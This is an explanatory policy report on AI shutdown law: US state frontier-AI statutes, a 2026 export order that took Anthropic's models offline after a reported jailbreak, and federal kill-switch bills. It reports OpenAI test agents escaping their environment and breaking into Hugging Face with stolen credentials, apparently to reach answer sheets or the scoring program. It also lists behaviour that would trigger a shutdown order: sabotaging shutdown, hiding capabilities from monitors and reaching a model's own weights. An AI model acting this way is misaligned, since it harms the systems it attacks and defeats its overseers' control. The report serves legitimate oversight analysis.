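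SB 53 penalises a company for not complying with its framework. A shutdown promise that appears only in a blog post or a separate policy, such as Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the law, is not part of that framework unless the framework adopts it. The attorney general could still sue if the promise was a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but not if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. A company that sincerely meant to shut down a model and later changed its mind would have a good defence.

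Under SB 53, as under SB 1047, developers can change their commitments without anyone's approval and have up to 30 days to publish the change. SB 53 also requires them to justify it. A developer that ignored a shutdown commitment before changing its framework would still have broken the law.

Outsiders may not know what a developer has committed to, because the developer can redact its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could plausibly argue that publishing its exact shutdown triggers would help attackers avoid them. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't expressly entitle the attorney general to see it on request.

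Under SB 53, a company also has the same reason as under SB 1047 to keep its shutdown conditions vague. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that protocols be specific enough for an outsider to check, and the annual audits that supported it.

The attorney general would therefore depend heavily on employees to learn that a company had broken a promise to stop a model. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary injunction and need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. SB 53 gives the court no similar power to act quickly against the model that the employee reported.

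## New York's RAISE Act and other state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53 but ended up close to it. The state Senate passed it on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. That version would have let a court order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not give courts that power.

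### No shutdown duty in any of the three texts

No version of the RAISE Act, whether introduced, passed, or rewritten, required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the act as inspired by California's SB 1047, which had a shutdown clause, so the drafters presumably knew about the clause and chose not to copy it.

The closest the passed version came to a shutdown requirement was a general duty, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Before deploying a model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.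 The attorney general could have argued that a developer of such a model needs a reliable way to stop it. The developer would have replied that legislators who wanted a shutdown mechanism could have used California's wording. That reply seems stronger for an ordinary chatbot than for a model that had already escaped its developer's control in tests.

### The bar on dangerous models

The passed version also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included using the model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The prohibition therefore covered a company's internal agents, much as SB 1047's did. It probably also covered models already on the market, because a developer that keeps a model available is still deploying it. The attorney general could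 have sought an injunction against any violation.

The bar on offering an unreasonably dangerous model was much closer than a reporting duty to a power to stop a model. A developer that fails to report an incident can end the violation by sending the report, which is all a judge enforcing the duty would order, and the model can keep running in the meantime. A developer that offers an unreasonably dangerous model can end the violation only by withdrawing the model or making it safer, so an order to obey the law may amount to an order to stop. The bar would also have required a developer to act on a danger it had discovered before any official knew of it.

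The bar still did not create a power to order shutdowns. The attorney general would have had to prove the risk to a judge, and the bar did not cover training runs. Because developers would have had no duty to be able to shut down their models, a developer might also have received an order that it could not carry out quickly.

The risk would have been hard to prove where the danger came from other people's misuse. Under the bill that passed, such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The New York State Senate's copy of the bill as introduced in March 2025 required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. A model that slightly raised the chance of a terrorist attack might have met the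 March test but would probably not have met the one that passed.

The Future of Privacy Forum lists the bar under the heading "strict liability". That is misleading, because strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, while a court judging whether a risk is unreasonable would normally consider the developer's precautions. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The attorney general would have chosen which cases to bring, but a judge would have decided them. The objection still has some force, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and a company facing a $10 million penalty might have withdrawn a model rather than test its interpretation in court.

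### What the governor's rewrite removed

Hochul made a similar complaint about vagueness in her signing memorandum, which criticised "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The agreed amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53, rather than defining the original terms more precisely. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed a complete rewrite and treated it as her best offer, though legislative leaders strengthened it somewhat.

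Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amending bill, S 8828, on 27 March 2026. The Assembly version, which the New York State Senate lists as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the ban on dangerous models nor the clause on injunctions.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability duty | None | None |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
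| Injunction | The attorney general may seek one | No provision |
| Main test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments also dropped a rule on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The bill as passed covered a distilled model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law covers one only if its own training exceeds the general threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore distil a dangerous model into a cheaper one that the law does not cover.

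### The law from January 2027

The amended act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. As in California, most duties fall on large frontier developers. Universities doing academic research in the state are exempt.

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which replaced the safety protocol required by the passed version of the act. The framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, including the response to critical safety incidents, but New York's wording is slightly stricter. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A developer that promised only to consider all options after an incident might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Even in New York, a developer could describe in detail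 a response that never included stopping the model.

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. But New York adopted California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger and its four kinds of incident, with the same gaps. The version the legislature passed would have required a developer to report within 72 hours that a model's weights had escaped, if the escape clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law, like SB 53, may not require developers to report such an escape.

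The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office. Every three months, they normally send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The office may pass incident reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It cannot order a developer to stop a model.

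One provision looks more like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts for government inquiries, but no information about whether the model is safe. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, or $365,000 for a full year. However, New York will no longer prohibit a company from running an unreasonably dangerous model. The contacts could still help in an emergency, because officials would know whom to ask for a shutdown.

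Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office has fairly broad power to make rules about information. It can consider requiring more reporting after an incident, so it might ask each developer whether it had stopped the model and how long that took. A rule requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism would be much harder to justify, because the act contains no such duty for the rule to implement. The office's own penalties cover disclosure statements and unpaid fees. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for missing an incident report, making a misleading statement or failing to follow its framework, and the penalties apply only to large developers.

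A court therefore cannot order a developer to withdraw a model under the RAISE Act, though the act preserves remedies under other laws. The attorney general would probably use section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business. If a developer had promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions and kept breaking that promise, a judge might order it to comply. The attorney general would have a much weaker case against a developer that had made no such promise.

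The state may also struggle to find out when a developer breaks a promise. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act otherwise follows the California and New York laws closely. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, does not bar dangerous models and has no clause on injunctions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney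 general and the state's emergency management agency, but neither may order a shutdown.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, which requires a developer to follow its own framework. Whether the auditor can examine a shutdown mechanism therefore depends on what the developer has promised in that framework.

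Suppose the hypothetical developer states in its framework that it can stop every copy of its current model within an hour. The auditor could read the procedure, check who may order a shutdown, and compare the stated time with the records of the last drill. If that drill took a day, the auditor would have to report a material deviation and the developer's explanation. It is less clear whether the auditor could require a live test. The act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, which should include drill records, but it does not expressly let them demand that a data centre go offline. If the developer refused a test, the auditor could explain in the report what evidence was missing.

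If the framework never mentions shutdown, the auditor has no shutdown commitment to check. The audits therefore strengthen the incentive to be vague, which SB 53 also creates, because a company that breaks a precise commitment risks a bad audit as well as a penalty (here up to $1 million for a first violation). The audit is still useful when a company advertises a capability it does not have. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

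The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may make redactions like those SB 53 allows. The same redactions apply to the copy state officials can request, so officials might not learn exactly how long a drill took. Employees may supply some of the missing information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates to the reporting employee, and that staff can also use the attorney general's hotline.

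New York's original bill would have required a more powerful audit than Illinois does. The audit would have covered compliance with the whole section containing the ban on dangerous models, so the auditor would have had to assess whether a model was too dangerous to use. An Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company did what it said it would do.

### Montana's draft duty on operators

Montana came closer to a shutdown requirement in an act written mainly to protect the use of computers from government restrictions. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) as SB 212 in January 2025. Its first version applied to any "deployer" (an organisation using an AI system) whose critical infrastructure facility was wholly or partly under the system's control. The deployer had to be able to disable that control and return the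 facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It also had to review and test a fallback plan every year for keeping the facility running without AI.

The Senate committee removed the requirement through an amendment that Zolnikov himself requested, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) and LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still describe the act in their captions as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

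Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. This duty applies "after deploying the system", with no deadline. A sensible policy would explain how staff can take back control, but the law does not require that or any test, and the act sets no penalty.

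Legislators also narrowed the range of systems the act covers. According to the final text from the Montana Legislature, it covers only systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", which the act does not define, and it exempts systems intended for a "narrow procedural task". An operator might claim that exemption for software that only adjusts valves, even though a wrong adjustment could be serious.

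The act may make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. It requires state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The first draft listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final text lists developing a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still defend a shutdown rule, though less easily than under the draft.

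Montana's draft would have required the operator to be able to disconnect an AI system, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to shut down the model. Suppose a water utility uses an agent, built on the hypothetical developer's current model, to control its pumps and chemical doses, and the agent starts making dangerous changes. Under Montana's draft, the utility would have needed a way to disconnect the agent and let its staff run the plant. It could have done so without the developer's help, and the model could have kept serving other customers. This would have worked equally well with a downloaded open-weight model, which no developer can recall.

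Under a duty like SB 1047's, the developer would have to be able to stop the model for all its customers at once. This is more useful than manual control at a single facility if the same fault appears in hundreds of plants, or if the model is attacking outside computers or helping someone make a weapon. A facility operator can't address those last two dangers by returning its own equipment to manual control. But the developer can't run the water plant after the model stops. If the utility has no working fallback, a shutdown meant to prevent one accident could cause another. The annual test in Montana's draft would have given the utility a chance to discover this problem before a real shutdown.

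## The federal order that took two models offline, June 2026

None of the state laws lets an official order a developer to stop a model, but a US Commerce Department letter about exports had much the same effect on 12 June 2026. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. No statute had required the company to be able to withdraw them.

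### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

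Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) for Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

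Most accounts mention a 90-minute deadline, but they disagree about what it applied to. Herrera and Nolan place it before the letter, as part of the demand to fix or remove the models. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), two lawyers who represented a customer challenging the order describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Herrera and Nolan's version seems more likely because it matches the account of a person close to Anthropic in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), who said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. A senior White House official said instead that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with ...". Both sources were anonymous and had a side to defend.

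Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main sentence, which Bloomberg (2026) quoted, required Anthropic until further notice to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

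Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### Eighteen days or nineteen

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Fortune (2026) put the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

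| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 9 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| From the evening of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| After 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could check a list of its users, which nobody could do for a product open to the public.

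Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The Spencer Fane lawyers count 18 days, ending when the controls were withdrawn, while the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts 19, ending when service returned. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also counts 18 days but dates the return of public access to 30 June, a day earlier than Anthropic does.

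### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS may do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

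Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It is private and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, would count as an export to Canada. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI policy, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of its effect on American business.

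The main legal difficulty is that an ordinary user receives only the model's answers, not its weights. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. If BIS already had that power, the bill would be largely unnecessary.

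The government could make two replies. One is that a rival could send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a deemed export.

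The other reply, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That would be a good reason to block those answers, but not to stop a foreign customer from getting help with a spreadsheet, unless the safeguards are too weak to separate the two kinds of request.

The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm also notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had abandoned it.

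Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the law was best suited to controlling model weights. A control on weights alone would have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing them, but the public could have kept using Fable 5.

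No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Rasser explains that the suit relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore set no precedent that the government or the next company to receive such a letter could rely on.

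### The disputed danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as his reason but gave no details. In public, officials talked more about the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been reachable. A source close to the company said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

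The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order. It got around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Concern about particular foreign users would better explain why Mythos 5 was included. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had expanded its list of Mythos users to include a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

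Hoefer (2026) also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. He cautions that the report rests on one source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the issue. Restricting foreign users makes more sense if the concern was access by China than if it was a jailbreak, which an American criminal could also use. Even then, it is hard to see why the restriction had to cover every foreigner.

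Anthropic says the government overreacted to a minor finding. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved it.

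Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a strong interest in getting that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter refuses harmless requests more often.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of such models, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body, for the assessment. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still be inadequate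 for a very dangerous model. But outsiders cannot judge whether CAISI's findings supported the order without seeing the assessment.

Hoefer traces the technical dispute to a disagreement about when a model should be restricted. Anthropic assumed that a model should face restrictions only if it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A government could instead restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever other tools are available, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic's comparisons are a good answer under its own view but mostly irrelevant under the other, and the government never announced which view it held.

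### Secret criteria and missing procedure

Four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the steps that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

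Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He said BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on "is informed" letters the way it does on licence applications. That explanation covers the form of the letter but not the separate steps in section 4817, which was half of the legal basis Lutnick had claimed.

The order also contradicted the administration's stated policy. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The Spencer Fane lawyers note that the executive order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration required Anthropic to have a licence. In July Kessler remarked that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That makes the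 route less voluntary than the executive order suggests.

The letter that ended the restriction left the rules unclear. According to the Spencer Fane lawyers, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He didn't say what would count as a breach, and he offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models.

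These critics mostly accept that the government needs some emergency power. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, if Congress creates it with a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Rasser would have a new agency check the claimed danger within 72 hours and choose a proportionate remedy, which for a narrow jailbreak might be only a patch and closer monitoring.

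Keeping the letter secret avoids publicizing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. That may justify keeping the technical evidence confidential for a while, but not the criteria, since a company can't design its safeguards to meet a standard it has never seen.

### A withdrawal, but probably not a full shutdown

Anthropic's response is useful evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw a large model. It removed customers' access in an evening, although Fable 5 was also on sale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Access through those platforms evidently stopped too, because Anthropic later promised to re-enable it, but public accounts don't give separate times for each. Conditions were favourable because the models had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their products around them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available as a fallback. Even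 so, according to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival.

The withdrawal was probably not a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it. The export order did not require Anthropic to stop every copy it controlled, and American employees could lawfully have kept using the models internally. Anthropic and CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute, which they could hardly have done without running it. Cutting off customers would not have been enough if the fear had been that the model would act on its own inside the company.

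An export restriction stops a service for everyone only if the developer can't tell foreign users from Americans. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving US citizens, no matter how dangerous the model was in their hands. The order also didn't require Anthropic to stop training any model, so the case doesn't show how to halt a training run.

The episode also doesn't show what would happen with copies outside the developer's control, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of these models. The developer of an open-weight model might not have needed a licence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public.

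Most importantly for shutdown law, Anthropic complied the same evening, though it objected publicly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had much to lose from criminal charges. A more defiant developer could have kept its servers running and asked a court to block the order on the grounds that Legion later raised. The government would then have had to persuade a judge, during an emergency, that answering a foreigner's question is an export. An express power to order a shutdown, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would avoid that argument.

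## The federal shutdown bills of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and it would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch but let the companies decide when to use it. He tried to pass it quickly in the Senate on 16 September, but another Republican blocked the attempt.

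### The attack on Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in the same week that OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. The company had been testing how well its models could hack. According to Anadolu Agency, the models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the models were after the test's answer sheets. But METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

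The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any point, since it ran their models, but it didn't know it had a reason to. A legal duty to have a shutdown capability would not have solved that problem. By 20 July the attack had been over for a week. Faster detection would have helped more, which is the purpose of the rule OpenAI later adopted on pausing agents after an automated alert.

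The sponsors argued that the attack showed the need for their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the attack probably had little influence on the bill's text, because the House draft is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### Which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. A company must comply if it meets three conditions:

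1. it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
2. it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
3. it earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, but the federal bill counts only revenue "from such technology". If that phrase refers to a particular model, the law would not apply to a new model until the calendar year after it had earned $500 million. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Developers replace their models so often that the law might rarely cover the most capable ones. The wording allows this reading, though the drafters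 almost certainly didn't intend it and a court might treat all of a company's models as one technology.

The bill covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, so a developer could also use a powerful model internally for months without being required to have a way to stop it. Anadolu Agency describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as still in internal testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a pre-release model.

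The bill handles cloud platforms better than SB 1047 did. A cloud company that runs somebody else's model and sells access to it is operating the model. If it earns enough from doing so, it must itself be able to stop the copies it runs, so nobody needs to work out whether the developer "controls" them. The bill is less clear about a software company that builds a product on a rented model. The company may be covered because it operates a system that incorporates the model, but it can only stop sending requests, not stop inference on another company's servers.

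Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes an interview in which Lieu said that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models. That is true of a developer that only publishes its weights, unless a court decides that a download is a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. But a developer that also earns $500 million by selling access to the model from its own servers appears to meet every condition for being covered. It would have to be able to stop its own service, though not the downloaded copies.

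The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could change much of this. It would write the rules on which companies and models the bill covers, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. It would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, taking into account the cost to small businesses, the models' capabilities and how developers make their weights available. CISA could close the gap for new models in its first rule. It could also extend the bill to open-weight developers, or narrow the definitions until hardly any company qualified.

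### What a developer would have to be able to do

The duty itself would also come from a CISA rule, again due within 90 days. The rule would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference, so that the model answers no requests;
2. end users' access to the model;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
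4. shut the model down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain what it involves beyond stopping inference. The drafters may have meant the software around the model, such as the tools that agents use. Listing inference separately from users' access is more useful, because it means the bill also covers the company's internal use of the model.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle their models, which means slowing them down by limiting requests or computing power. Anadolu Agency also lists reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the requirements. However, the bill's text only obliges CISA to consider requiring these measures. The same list includes suspending a model and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.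 The bill calls the list a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes the title of O'Brien, Ee and Williams's study. CISA could consider all of these measures and require none, in which case the secretary might later order a company to throttle a model when the company had never built a way to do it.

The bill's list omits training, which came first in SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. The hypothetical developer would have to be able to stop its API but not the training run on its rented cluster. This makes little difference to the developer, since cancelling a training run is easy, but it matters more to the government. The secretary could argue that halting a run is a "proportionate" response to an incident, but the developer could reply that Congress listed the available actions and left training out.

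The bill doesn't set a time limit for stopping a model or require drills. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. That deadline is three months after the one for the binding rule, so companies might have to build their shutdown mechanisms before seeing the government's advice.

### What would trigger an order

The secretary's power to issue orders would not depend on CISA's rules, because the bill grants it directly. The secretary could use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

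1. somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
2. a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
3. a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

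The bill's examples of a loss of control include a model changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure.

The secretary can act on sabotage, concealment or loss of control even if nobody has been hurt. Under SB 53, by contrast, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it has caused death or injury. If a model gained access to its own weights, the secretary could order it shut down before it copied them anywhere, which is when a shutdown would be most useful.

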